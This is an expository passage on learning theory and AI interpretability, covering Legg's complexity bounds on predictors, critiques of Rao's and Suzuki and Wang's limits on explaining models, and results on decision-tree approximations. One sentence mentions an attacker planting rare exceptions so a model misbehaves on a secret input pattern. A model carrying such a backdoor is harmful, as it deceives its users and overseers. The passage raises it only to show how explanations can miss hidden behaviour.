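Legg's predictor needs the number h because a program may take arbitrarily long to print its next symbol. A time limit on the generating programs removes both the need for h and the lower bound. In Lemma 6.2, Legg describes one fixed predictor that, after n symbols of data, runs every program of length n or less for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps the programs that have printed at least n + 1 symbols and whose first n symbols match the data. It then predicts symbol n + 1 of whichever remaining program comes first on an ordered list, or outputs 1 if no program remains.

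This predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps for all sufficiently large n. Once n is large enough, that program always qualifies. Only finitely many programs come before it on the list, and each of these either keeps agreeing with the data, so following it does no harm, or eventually stops qualifying. The predictor might fit on a page, yet it learns these sequences however complex they are.

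The lower bound therefore depends only on sequences that are extremely slow to generate. For each of them, every generating program exceeds the 2^n-step limit infinitely often. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 2^100 steps. Legg adds that the lemma still holds if 2^n is replaced with a faster-growing computable function, such as 2^(2^n), so these sequences are practically impossible to compute. As far as anyone knows, the processes that produce text, images and measurements are not nearly this slow. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that learning from such data requires a complex learner.

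Lemma 6.2 shows that a predictor this powerful need not be complex, but the short predictor is too slow to use. After 20 symbols, it runs about 2.1 million programs for 2.1 million steps each, or 4.4 trillion steps for a single prediction. After 50 symbols, a prediction needs about 5 × 10^30 steps, which would take a computer running 10^18 steps per second about 160,000 years. The predictor considers a 1,000-bit program only after seeing 1,000 symbols, when one prediction takes about 2^2002 steps.

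Legg also points out that the lower bound survives if the measure of complexity includes running time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. Every fast predictor is therefore wrong on some sequence that takes little longer to generate than the predictions. For a language model, one can produce such a sequence by repeatedly appending the word or word fragment that the model considers least likely. This version of the bound is closer to practice, but a predictor can meet it by running longer instead of having a longer program. The failure is also easy to explain, since the sequence is built at every step from what the model considers least likely.

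### Easier versions of the problem

Legg ends the paper by asking how to change the problem so that it is neither impossible nor trivial. Limiting only the time or memory of the generating programs makes it trivial, because the slow predictor then learns every sequence they generate. Legg suggests restricting both the generating programs and the predictors, and measuring how quickly a predictor learns.

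Leshem takes as a benchmark all primitive-recursive predictors. These are predictors whose programs use only loops with a number of repetitions fixed before the loop starts, so they always halt. They can still be astronomically slow. Because a computer can list them all, one program can run more and more of them side by side, reduce the weight of those that err, and predict by weighted vote. No number like h is necessary, since every program on the list is certain to answer. Leshem proves that on any sequence of N bits, the expected errors of the combined predictor exceed those of predictor number e on the list by at most

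e(e + 1)/2 + √N · (ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + 0.43).

For predictor number 1,000 and ten billion symbols, this is about 1.9 million extra errors, or 0.02 per cent of the symbols. The diagonal argument still shows that the combined predictor cannot itself be primitive recursive. If it were, it would keep failing on some primitive-recursive sequence.

*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) takes a different approach, replacing Kolmogorov complexity with measures of simplicity that a fast algorithm can exploit. One is the size of the smallest straight-line program, a list of instructions that each join two earlier pieces of the sequence. If m instructions suffice for the first n symbols, Kosoy's predictor makes at most a constant times m log n mistakes on them. For example, one builds the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001, by repeatedly appending a copy of everything so far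 with the 0s and 1s swapped. Each doubling needs only two instructions, one for the longer sequence and one for its swapped copy. About 40 instructions therefore produce the first million symbols, so the predictor makes at most a constant times 800 mistakes. On sequences this compressible, the predictor's total running time is also nearly proportional to the length of the data.

Kosoy's predictor is a single fixed algorithm that works on both simple and complex sequences, but makes more mistakes on complex ones. The diagonal construction still produces a sequence on which every prediction is wrong. Its n mistakes can number at most a constant times m log n, so the size m of its straight-line program must be at least proportional to n / log n. The sequence therefore hardly compresses as a straight-line program, even though it has a short ordinary program. Since it isn't simple under this measure,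 its existence doesn't prevent one short, fast predictor from learning every sequence that is simple.

### Complex learners and opaque models

Even where Legg's lower bound applies, the required complexity need not make the predictor or the models it learns hard to understand. The predictor that contains h, for example, has an algorithm that takes a paragraph to describe. Almost all of the predictor's complexity lies in h, the number of programs that print forever. That definition is clear, but people lack a way to compute h or check a proposed value. Each matched prediction also comes with the program that produced it, which is at most n bits long. When the data are 010101…, the predictor settles on a program that alternates 0 and 1, which anyone can follow.

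A predictor can also be complex without being powerful. One that outputs a stored list of a million random bits, one at each step, and 0 ever after has a complexity of about a million bits, but it learns only sequences that are all zeros from some point on. In his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point about a parallel theorem on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program ever stops. The theorem limits the size of the programs for which a given program can solve this problem to the solver's own complexity plus a constant. Yudkowsky observes that this is only an upper limit and expects a real solver to fall far short of it. Adding complexity to a system therefore does not necessarily add to what it can solve. Legg's bound likewise gives a minimum complexity for a certain power, but it does not guarantee that a complex predictor has any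 particular power.

Conversely, a simple learner can output a complicated model. A training program of a few megabytes can produce a neural network whose weights take up more than 100 billion bits. The complexity of the weights is at most the combined complexity of the training program, the data and any random numbers, plus a constant, and the data can contribute far more than the program. Similarly, a PAC learner that outputs the first rule in a list to fit the examples has a short program whenever the list has a short definition, however long the chosen rule is. Theorem 4.3 bounds the learner's complexity before it has seen any data, so it implies nothing about the complexity of the resulting model or whether a person could explain its outputs.

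## Why an explanation shorter than the model must be wrong somewhere

Legg's bounds concern the learner's program before it has seen any data. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies Kolmogorov complexity to the learned model. It treats the model f and an explanation g as functions from inputs to outputs. An explanation counts as interpretable if some program of at most k bits computes it, where k represents how much a person can take in. Its error is the distance between its outputs and the model's, averaged over a distribution of inputs or measured on the worst input.

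The central result is the complexity gap theorem. If K(g) < K(f) − c, where c depends only on the universal machine, then g and f differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The argument works even with c = 0, so an explanation one bit simpler than the model must have an error somewhere. It also holds for every program, including ones people follow easily. A conjunction over 20 features has no exact description shorter than its shortest program, but that program is short, so nobody needs a simpler one. The theorem therefore matters only for models whose shortest program is too long for a person to follow. Even for those, it leaves open how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, which ones, and whether they matter.

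### One wrong input, or many

The difference in complexity between a model and its explanation is a poor guide to how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of 20 features are present, but reverses its answer on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. Singling out 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs takes about 11,500 bits, so for almost every choice the model is at least roughly that complex. The explanation "an odd number of the features are present" takes perhaps 100 bits. It leaves out 99 per cent of the model's complexity but is wrong on less than 0.1 per cent of the inputs. If the model had no exceptions, the explanation "an even number of the features are present" would be about as complex as the model but wrong on every input.

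If the 1,000 exceptional inputs never occur in practice, the short explanation is right whenever anyone uses it. Rao claims in Lemma 2.15 that every explanation simpler than the model has a positive average error, whatever the distribution of inputs, but this example refutes the lemma for any distribution that gives the exceptions zero probability. In the proof, Rao replaces the model with a simpler one that agrees with it on all the inputs that occur, and wrongly treats the existence of this simpler model as a contradiction.

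But a few exceptions can be the most important fact about a model. An attacker might have planted them so that the model misbehaves when an input contains a secret pattern. The 100-bit explanation would then be right on 99.9 per cent of inputs but useless for finding the attack.

Rao also derives a minimum error from the complexity gap. The worst-case error of a simpler explanation is at least the smallest distance between one of the model's outputs and any other possible output. For yes-or-no outputs that distance is 1, which adds nothing to the fact that the explanation is wrong on some input. If outputs can be any real number, another output can be arbitrarily close to the model's, so the minimum is zero.

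### Random rules

Rao's Theorem 2.21 is meant to establish a stronger result, a large average error. It concerns a yes-or-no rule over n features, with each of the rule's 2^n answers set by a coin flip. The theorem claims that with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), every explanation of up to about 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For n = 10, the full table of answers takes 1,024 bits, and the claim covers explanations of up to about 1,014 bits.

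Any large table of yes-or-no answers can be described in about half as many bits, with errors on at most about a quarter of the inputs. For a table of 1,024 answers, the description stores the first 514 exactly and uses one more bit to record the more common answer among the other 510. Guessing that answer for all 510 is wrong on at most 255 of them, or 24.9 per cent of the 1,024 inputs. The description takes 515 bits, plus a fixed overhead for the program that reads them, which is negligible for large tables.

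The mistake is in the last step of the proof. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of at most k bits. Any one of them, chosen before the coin flips, matches three quarters of the flips with probability at most e^(−2^n/8), which is about 2^(−0.18 × 2^n). The product of these two numbers bounds the probability that some explanation does this well, but it is small only while k stays below about 0.18 × 2^n. When k is close to 2^n, the product is about 2^(0.82 × 2^n), which is far above 1 and therefore useless as a bound on a probability. Both exponents are then proportional to 2^n and the first has the larger coefficient, so the second factor does not shrink fast enough to dominate, as Rao argues it does. For n = 10, the argument is valid up to 173 bits.

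A standard result from coding theory shows that the repaired limit is almost the best possible. About 2^(0.81 × 2^n) tables differ from any one table in at most a quarter of the answers, where 0.81 is the binary entropy of 1/4, −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾. Since there are 2^(2^n) possible tables, a list that contains a table this close to each of them needs at least about 2^(0.19 × 2^n) members, and a list only slightly longer is enough. A fixed program can build such a list by brute force, so the explanation only has to give a position in it. For n = 10 this takes roughly 193 bits, plus about 14 bits for corrections that matter in so small a table, plus the overhead of the program, whereas the figure from Theorem 2.21 is above 1,000 bits.

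The same formula shows how the length of an explanation must grow with its accuracy. An explanation that is right on 90 per cent of a random rule's answers must be about 53 per cent as long as the full table, and one that is right on 99 per cent must be about 92 per cent as long. With 30 features, even an explanation that is wrong on a quarter of the answers needs about 200 million bits. So the corrected theorem still shows that almost all yes-or-no rules over many features have no readable explanation that is even moderately accurate.

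However, no learner can learn these rules. If coin flips set the answers, the labelled examples carry no information about the other inputs, so the learned model will be right on about half of them. A model that does well on new inputs must rely on some regularity, and a random rule has none. Rao suggests more cautiously that complex systems may resemble random functions in some regions of their input space. That is plausible for inputs unlike any in the training data, because training did not reward consistent behaviour on them.

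### Smooth functions

Many models output a number that changes gradually as the inputs change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance t changes the output by at most L·t. Rao considers such functions on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and, in Theorem 3.2, explains any of them by dividing the cube into small cells and listing the function's value at the centre of each. For fixed d and a worst-case error of δ, this takes on the order of (L/δ)^d · log(L/δ) bits. The construction is correct, so a description of this length is enough.

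Theorem 3.4 is meant to show that long descriptions are also necessary. Under the theorem, every explanation of at most k bits has a worst-case error of at least a constant times L · 2^(−k/d). But the function that returns its first input is 1-Lipschitz, and a one-line program computes it with zero error, which contradicts the positive lower bound. The Lipschitz condition sets a maximum on how much the function varies within a region, but Rao treats it as a minimum. Rao also confuses the number of short programs with the number of outputs of one program, and so assumes that a program of k bits can output at most 2^(k+1) different values.

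The correct lower bound on explanation length holds for some smooth functions but not all. Dividing each side of the d-dimensional unit cube into m equal parts gives m^d cells. If each cell contains either a small peak or a small pit, with slope L and a height or depth of L/(2m), there are 2^(m^d) possible functions. An explanation with an error below L/(2m) is enough to tell whether each cell contains a peak or a pit, so two different functions can't share an explanation. Most of these functions therefore need explanations of about m^d bits. With L = 1 and an error just below 0.05, m is 10, so most of the functions in ten dimensions require about ten billion bits.

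This bound is also much larger than the one Rao claims. Solved for k, Theorem 3.4 would require only about d · log₂(L/δ) bits, or 43 bits in the same example if the constant is 1. Even if it were correct, the theorem could not confirm that the length must grow exponentially with the dimension, as Rao says it does. The landscapes do confirm this growth, but only for the worst functions. The latest version of Rao's paper, the second, still contains both this theorem and the one on random rules.

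In Theorem 3.15, Rao claims that on the order of log(Lr/δ) bits are enough for an explanation that needs to hold only within a distance r of one input. This is right for r up to δ/L, because the function barely changes and a single constant is enough. For larger r, the proof divides the neighbourhood into regions and gives each its own constant, but does not count the bits needed to specify those constants. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.5 contains at least 59,049 cells with sides of 0.1, so some functions need about 59,000 bits there. The proof therefore guarantees short local explanations only where the function is nearly constant.

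Real data also fill very little of the space of possible inputs. Rao shows that the average error for a smooth function depends on the dimension of the set where the data lie. If 1,000 measurements vary in only ten independent ways, the exponent is 10 rather than 1,000. Dividing each of those ten directions into ten steps still gives ten billion cells. But this limit is for the worst smooth function, and a trained model may have a simpler shape, such as a linear one.

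### Rao's regulatory trilemma

Rao draws a "trilemma" from these results: no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible explanation error. In the proof, Rao asserts that the minimum error from the complexity gap exceeds any negligible threshold once the model is complex enough. But that minimum depends on which outputs are possible, not on how complex the model is. For example, a model that follows the odd-number rule over 100 features, with random exceptions on 0.1 per cent of the inputs, has a complexity on the order of 10^28 bits. This is far beyond any human limit, yet a one-sentence explanation of the model is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

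The corrected theorem on random rules supports a weaker claim, that some models have no short explanation that is even roughly accurate. No law can therefore guarantee such an explanation for every conceivable model. The theorem does not settle whether this limits *capable* models, because a model can be capable without being complex. Legg's predictor, for example, is capable and short, but extremely slow.

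Rao also applies the complexity gap theorem, and the minimum error derived from it, to Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires "sufficient transparency" for high-risk systems. Rao suggests that this requirement may conflict with accuracy. The theorem creates no such conflict, because an explanation can be sufficient without being exact on every input. Rao's practical advice, which is better than the proof behind it, is that regulators should state how complex an explanation may be and how much error they will accept, separately for each purpose.

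### An inequality that includes the environment

The random rules show that a bound on explanations means little unless it accounts for what the model is good at. Suzuki and Wang (2026) account for this in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They claim a "quadrilemma", in which no AI system can operate in a complex environment, perform well, and have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. Their slides from May 2026 illustrate why all four conditions are necessary. A system that answers "I am an AI" to every question is easy to explain but useless. A system whose task is to repeat the prompt is perfect and easy to explain, because the task is trivial. For any system, the source code and weights together are a complete explanation that nobody can read.

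They describe a model by the probability Q(y | x) that it gives to each output y after a prompt x. Its performance on a correct output is the log perplexity, log₂(1/Q(y | x)), which is 1 bit if the model gave that output probability 1/2 and 10 bits if it gave it 1/1,024. Lower is better. An explanation for the prompt x is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpretation function, can compute all the probabilities Q(y | x) from it to any desired precision. Finally, K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. If the explanation is ℓ bits long, their Theorem 1 states that

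log₂(1/Q(y | x)) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ K(y | x) − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the prompt or the output. The same inequality holds for averages over the environment.

The proof combines a fixed decoder, the explanation and a codeword for y into a program that prints y. A computer can work out the probability of every possible output from the explanation, then assign short codewords to likely outputs and long ones to unlikely outputs. If four outputs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, for example, the codewords can be 0, 10, 110 and 111. In general, the codeword for y is at most a few bits longer than log₂(1/Q(y | x)). The whole program cannot be shorter than K(y | x). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

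Suppose a typical correct output takes 10,000 bits to specify given the prompt, and the model's average log perplexity is 2,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation must then average at least about 7,974 bits, minus the constant. This is about 1,000 characters of text, or less than half a page.

### Noise, fixed facts and one-bit answers

The inequality is correct, but it does not imply the quadrilemma as stated in words. Suppose the right output is always a fresh series of 1,000 coin flips. Nearly every such output has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the environment is as complex as it can be for outputs of this length. The best possible model gives each series a probability of 2^(−1000), so its log perplexity is 1,000 bits. The sentence "all series of 1,000 bits are equally likely" specifies that model exactly. A complex environment can therefore have an optimal model with a short,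 completely faithful explanation.

This is consistent with the theorem because the 1,000 bits of perplexity balance the 1,000 bits of complexity. But "good performance" must then mean low perplexity in absolute terms, so predicting as well as possible is not enough to satisfy the condition.

Suzuki and Wang point out that the inequality would tell us nothing about the explanation if expected complexity were replaced with the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the output is once the prompt is known. The log perplexity alone is always at least the entropy, so the inequality would hold for an explanation of any length. The bound on length therefore comes from the amount by which complexity exceeds entropy. In their example, an environment has one prompt and one right answer, a fixed string that no short program generates. The entropy is zero, but an accurate model must still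 contain the string, and so must a faithful explanation.

For example, a model that recites a town's telephone directory on request must store all the numbers, and a faithful explanation of its output must list them too. Most people would still say they understand the model if they know that it recites the directory.

A complex environment doesn't always require a complex model. In an appendix, Suzuki and Wang start from a simple distribution over outputs and slightly raise the probability of one extremely complex string, lowering another probability to compensate. A program can recover the string by comparing the two distributions, so the altered distribution is about as complex as the string, which can be arbitrarily complex. But a simple model that ignores the change still achieves nearly optimal perplexity. For this reason, they chose to measure the complexity of individual outputs.

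That choice weakens the theorem when the outputs are short. If a model only approves or refuses loans, two tiny programs can print both outputs, so K(y | x) never exceeds a constant. The right-hand side of the inequality is then also at most a constant, and the theorem allows an explanation of almost any length, even for a classifier with billions of weights. The explanation "For this applicant, the model refuses with probability 0.98" is already completely faithful in the paper's sense, because it determines both of the model's probabilities for that prompt.

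More generally, a program can always contain the output word for word. K(y | x) is therefore at most the length of y plus a constant, so the theorem can never rule out an explanation longer than a typical output, however well the model performs. For a 500-word chatbot answer, it cannot require more than about 500 words of explanation, which take about as long to read as the answer. The limit is higher for images, since a 512 by 512 pixel image at 24 bits per pixel takes 6.3 million bits before compression.

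An explanation of the whole model must cover every prompt, so, as Suzuki and Wang note, it can be at most a constant shorter than an explanation for one prompt. This adds little by itself, but treating many prompts as a single long input and their answers as a single long output can strengthen the bound. Suppose coin flips determine the right answers for all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 features. Together the answers have a complexity of about 1,048,576 bits. A model that gives each right answer probability 0.99 has a total log perplexity of about 15,200 bits, so a completely faithful explanation of the whole model needs more than a million bits. If the right answers instead follow a conjunction, their joint complexity is about 32 bits plus a constant, and the bound is trivial.

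What the bound requires in practice therefore depends on how much irreducible detail real tasks contain. Lower bounds on what accurate models must store address this question more directly. Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can compute the complexity of a realistic environment. They hypothesise that no short program will generate text well, because text generation did not work well until large models arrived. This evidence, which the argument from expert systems also uses, makes a short program for general conversation unlikely, but it isn't part of the theorem.

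### What length leaves out

Rao defines interpretability by length. Suzuki and Wang need only the weaker claim that an interpretable explanation must be short, because ruling out short explanations then rules out interpretable ones. They support this claim with figures on human limits. At 238 words a minute, a person reading day and night for a year would take in about four billion bits, far less than the weights of even a small language model take up. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

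These figures are a good reason not to count a file of weights as an explanation, but they do not show that a whole explanation must be short. Nobody has memorised a country's laws, yet a lawyer can explain a particular ruling by finding the few provisions that apply. A long explanation of a model could work the same way if it had a good index and each decision depended on only a few pages. Suzuki and Wang consider a different objection, that a long text may be easy to follow because it repeats itself, and correctly answer that such a text has a short equivalent. Their answer does not cover a body of law, which people can use even though it is not repetitive.

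The constant c also reflects what the reader already knows, because it includes the length of the interpretation function. For a human reader, that function is the person's knowledge of language and the world. Someone who knows that Tokyo is the capital of Japan doesn't need the explanation to include this fact. If an interpretation function contains an encyclopaedia, explanations that use it can be shorter by up to the length of the encyclopaedia, and c grows to match. The theorem remains true, but the lower limit on explanation length may then be zero or negative.

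Short explanations can also be useless. A network's training program, data and random seed determine its weights exactly, if the hardware does the arithmetic the same way each time. Suzuki and Wang accept any explanation that a fixed program can decode, so the program, data and seed together count as a completely faithful explanation by their definition. For a language model, the data may be longer than the weights, but a chess network that learns only by playing against itself needs no outside data. Its explanation consists of the rules of chess, the training program and the seed, perhaps a megabyte in total. If the network has 50 million weights of 32 bits each, this explanation is about 200 times shorter than the weights. It reproduces every move the network makes, but it does not help anyone understand why the network gave up a bishop.

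The 193-bit explanation of a random rule gives the rule's position in an enormous list. Like the training recipe, it is short because it leaves nearly all the computation to whoever decodes it. Kolmogorov complexity ignores that computation, since it sets no limit on running time. Suzuki and Wang name time limits as a subject for future research. A limit would exclude the training recipe for any reader who cannot repeat the training, but it would not make the remaining short programs readable. Small decision trees over familiar features come closer to what a reader needs.

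The complexity gap theorem compares an explanation with the shortest program for the model, not with the file of weights, so an exact explanation of the chess network could in principle be as short as the recipe. Nobody knows how to find a readable explanation that short, and the theorem does not settle whether one exists.

### Explaining part of a model

Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop trying to describe a model's behaviour completely and instead explain the parts that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume no explanation is completely faithful. This advice is sensible for a general-purpose chatbot, because the known complete descriptions are far too long to read. But it is too sweeping for a small classifier with a simple rule. The exact explanation of such a classifier may fit on one line, and the theorem is no reason to stop looking for it.

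A partial explanation is more useful if it comes with a statement of its limits. Rao proposes that each explanation requirement specify the inputs it covers, the error it allows and the form the explanation may take. A bank could then promise that a stated rule matches its model on 98 per cent of small-loan applications, and make no claim about mortgages.

Suzuki and Wang leave the limits of partial explanations to future work, but their inequality implies one. An explanation that assigns probabilities to outputs is completely faithful to some model, even if it is not the model in question, so the inequality applies to it. In the earlier example, where outputs take 10,000 bits and the model's log perplexity is 2,000, a 500-bit explanation used as a predictor has a log perplexity of at least about 9,480 bits, minus the constant. It therefore accounts for very little of the model's skill at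 prediction. The explanation may still state correctly that the model always replies in the language of the prompt and never gives out a telephone number, and many users care most about properties like these.

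## When a classifier has a small approximation built from simple features

A reader can check each step of a small decision tree, which is not true of every short program. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) studied which classifiers such trees can approximate and how deep the trees must be. They proved that if the set of tests the trees can use has finite VC dimension, there are only three possibilities. In the most favourable one, a single depth is enough for every level of accuracy. Which possibility applies depends on both the classifier and the tests.

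### Approximable and interpretable classifiers

Let c be a yes-or-no classifier, either a learned model or a concept, and let the vocabulary H be a set of yes-or-no tests on the input. The error of a decision tree over H under a distribution P is the probability that the tree's output differs from c's on a random input from P.

Bressan and colleagues call c *approximable* by H if, for every distribution P and every ε > 0, some finite tree over H, however deep, has error at most ε. They call c *interpretable* by H if there is a function f such that, for every P and every small enough ε, some tree over H of depth at most f(ε) has error at most ε. The same f must work for every P, but how small ε must be can depend on P.

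One might expect many grades of interpretability, with the depth growing slowly as ε shrinks for some classifiers and very fast for others. But for any vocabulary of finite VC dimension, exactly one of these statements is true:

- c is not approximable by H.
- c is approximable by H but not interpretable, so no function of ε limits the depth for all distributions.
- There is a number K such that, for every distribution and every ε, some tree of depth at most K has error at most ε.

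Even when the depth is constant, different distributions or values of ε can require different trees. Suppose the inputs are numbers, H contains the test "is x at least q?" for every fraction q, and c outputs "yes" when x is at least √2. For any distribution and any ε, a fraction slightly below √2 gives a one-test tree with error at most ε, so K is 1. But no finite tree over H matches c on all numbers, and higher accuracy can require a different fraction.

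Bressan and colleagues also describe the classifiers of constant depth algebraically. Their construction starts with H and adds every classifier that single tests in H can approximate arbitrarily well, such as the threshold at √2. It then adds every classifier that can be built from these in finitely many steps using "and", "or" and "not". If H has finite VC dimension, the result is exactly the set of classifiers interpretable by H.

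### A disk and three vocabularies

Any of the three statements can apply to a disk in the plane. Let c output "yes" within distance 1 of the origin and "no" elsewhere. Suppose first that the tests only compare the horizontal coordinate with a threshold. The points (0, 0) and (0, 2) pass and fail the same tests, although only (0, 0) is in the disk. If each point has probability 1/2, every tree has an error of 1/2, so the disk is not approximable.

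If H contains all half-planes, so that a test can use which side of any straight line a point lies on, the disk becomes approximable. Bressan and colleagues show this with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each point the label of the closest example. The rule divides the plane into regions with straight edges, so a tree over half-planes can reproduce it, and enough examples make its error arbitrarily small.

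But the disk is not interpretable by half-planes. To show this, we place one point just inside the circle and one just outside in each of N equally spaced directions from the origin, and give all 2N points equal probability. A tree can classify both points of a pair correctly only if one of its lines passes between them. A line crosses the circle at most twice, so if the points are close enough to the circle, each line separates at most two pairs. For an error of at most 0.05, the tree must separate at least 90 per cent of the pairs, which takes at least 0.45N lines. A tree of depth K contains at most 2^K − 1 tests, so 1,000 pairs require a depth of at least 9, and a million pairs require at least 19. Since N can be arbitrarily large, no depth is enough for every distribution.

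This failure does not make the disk opaque on any particular input. For every finite list of points, some finite tree over half-planes classifies all of them correctly, but no single depth limit works for all such lists.

The disk becomes interpretable if a margin around it contains no inputs. If no input lies between distance 1 and distance 1.01 from the origin, a regular polygon with 32 sides fits around the disk and inside the margin. A tree can find which of 32 equal sectors contains the point in five tests, using lines through the origin, and then use a sixth test to check whether the point is on the inner side of the polygon's edge. For a margin of 0.0001, a polygon with 256 sides is enough, and the tree needs nine tests.

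Disks are PAC learnable even without a margin, although they are not interpretable by half-planes. A point is in a disk if x² + y² is at most some linear expression in x and y, which is a linear condition on the three quantities x, y and x² + y². *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives n + 1 as the VC dimension of linear conditions on n quantities, so disks have VC dimension at most 4. By the general bound from 1989, about 5,700 examples are then enough for an error of 0.05 with confidence 0.99. This holds for every distribution, including the pairs of points that make half-plane trees so deep.

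Yet a learner can describe a disk with three numbers, its radius and the two coordinates of its centre, and anyone can understand that rule. If we add disks to the vocabulary, the tree needs only one test.

The lack of a depth limit also depends on inputs lying arbitrarily close to the circle. If the inputs are pixels on a screen, there are only finitely many. For a disk with a radius of 500 pixels, centred on a pixel, the nearest pixel outside is √250,001, or about 500.001, from the centre. A polygon with 2,048 sides fits in the gap, so a tree with 12 tests classifies every pixel correctly. More generally, if the number of possible inputs is finite, every approximable classifier has an exact tree of some fixed depth, because a tree needs only enough tests to separate each "yes" input from each "no" input. A digital computer can receive only finitely many inputs of a given size, so the important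 question for real models is how large that depth is.

### Why the depth stops growing

The proof derives a constant depth limit from a weak assumption, a depth limit f that may apply only to very small errors. The first step is to show that some fixed depth d gives an error of at most 1/4 under every distribution. If no such depth existed, then for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, there would be a distribution P_k under which every tree of depth f(2^(−k)/4) had an error above 1/4. Consider the mixture that draws from each P_k with probability 2^(−k). On this mixture, every tree of depth f(2^(−k)/4) has an error above 2^(−k)/4. Since this holds for every k, the depth limit f fails on the mixture even for arbitrarily small errors, which contradicts the assumption.

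An error of 1/4 is poor, but boosting can combine weak rules into an accurate one. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) gives the classic threshold as 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss, and any rate below that is enough to start from. To boost a tree, we take the inputs that reach each leaf and reweight them so that c outputs "yes" on half of their total weight. We then find a tree of depth d with an error of at most 1/4 on the reweighted inputs, attach it at that leaf, and repeat the process on the larger tree.

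A potential function measures progress. If q is the share of "yes" inputs at an ending, the potential there is 2√(q(1 − q)), which is 1 when the inputs are evenly mixed and 0 when they all have the same label. Each round multiplies the average potential by at most √(3/4), or about 0.87, and the tree's error is at most half the average potential. The error is therefore below 1 per cent after 28 rounds and below 0.01 per cent after 60. The depth is d times the number of rounds, so it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. This argument works for every vocabulary, including those of infinite VC dimension.

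Bressan and colleagues remove the logarithm using John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem for two-player games. In their game, one player picks a tree of depth d and the other picks a point from a finite set. The first player wins if the tree agrees with c on that point. For every way of choosing the point at random, some tree wins at least 3/4 of the time. The theorem, as *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One* (2026) states it, then guarantees a way of choosing the *tree* at random that wins at least 3/4 of the time on every point in the set.

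The set has to be finite because the theorem can fail for infinite games. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) gives an example in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. If you know how likely your opponent is to choose each number, you can name one large enough to win 99 per cent of the time. But no single random strategy does well against every number your opponent might name.

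A majority vote turns the random choice of trees into one classifier. If k randomly chosen trees vote, the probability that the majority is wrong on a given point is at most e^(−k/8). With more than 8 ln n trees, these probabilities sum to less than 1 over all n points, so some group of k trees has a majority that is right on every point. For a thousand points, 56 trees are enough, and for a billion, 166 are. Applying the k trees one after another gives a single tree of depth kd. This depth still grows with the number of points, as it does in the corresponding lemma in *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One*.

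This growth disappears if H has finite VC dimension. The set of trees of depth d then has finite VC dimension too, and so does the reversed class, in which each point is a function on trees whose value is whether the tree classifies that point correctly. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that for such a class, averages over a large enough random sample are nearly correct for all members at once, a property called uniform convergence. Here the members are points and the sample consists of trees, so a fixed number k of trees is enough for their majority vote to be correct at every point, however many points there are. Uniform convergence also extends the result from points to distributions, because a tree of depth kd that correctly classifies every point in a large random sample from P has small error under P. The depth kd depends on c and H, but not on P or ε.

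### Vocabularies of infinite VC dimension

For vocabularies of infinite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove only that an interpretable classifier has trees whose depth grows at most logarithmically in 1/ε. They leave open whether constant depth is enough here too, but a simple example shows that it is not.

In one example, the inputs are records of elections of any size in which at least two thirds of the voters chose the same side. The classifier c outputs "yes" if "yes" won. Each test in H specifies one voter for each electorate size, such as voter 7 of 30 and voter 112 of 300, and outputs that voter's vote. In each election, a randomly chosen voter is on the winning side with probability at least 2/3. So for every distribution over elections, some test has an error of at most 1/3, and boosting gives trees of logarithmic depth.

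Suppose there are 300 voters, and a tree reads 100 votes that are all "yes". The other 200 may all be "no", so the tree cannot be right in every case. In general, an exact tree for m voters must read more than m/3 of the votes. If all possible elections of one size are equally likely, a small enough ε permits no mistakes, so no constant depth is enough for all sizes. When the winner and the voters on the winning side are random and the electorate is large, a tree that reads D votes has an error of at least about (1/2)(2/3)^D. The depth must then grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε, as it does in the boosted trees.

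Bressan and colleagues obtain a similar classification for other measures of complexity, including the size of a circuit that combines the tests. Under these measures, an interpretable classifier has constant complexity if the vocabulary has finite VC dimension, and at most polynomial complexity otherwise.

### How large the constant can be

The theorem doesn't specify K, and the values from the proof are very large. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces an explicit form of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's uniform convergence bound. If the reversed class has a VC dimension of 10, this bound requires about 10,500 voting trees, for a total depth of 10,500d. The boosted tree with an error of 1 per cent has a depth of only 28d, and it remains shallower until ε falls below about 10^(−650). The constant bound is important mathematically, but it doesn't improve on the logarithmic bound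 at any accuracy a user would ask for. The best tree may be far shallower than either bound.

In some cases even the best tree is too large to read. Consider a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, with no inputs between distance 1 and distance 1.1 from its centre. Bressan and colleagues show that with such a margin the ball is interpretable by half-spaces, the higher-dimensional equivalent of half-planes. But each leaf of a tree covers a convex region, and a convex region that avoids the ball must lie beyond some flat boundary that also avoids it. Such a boundary cuts off less than one part in 10^37 of the sphere of radius 1.1. A tree that uses half-spaces and correctly classifies every point in the ball and on that sphere therefore needs more than 10^37 leaves, while a tree that can test distance from the centre needs only two.

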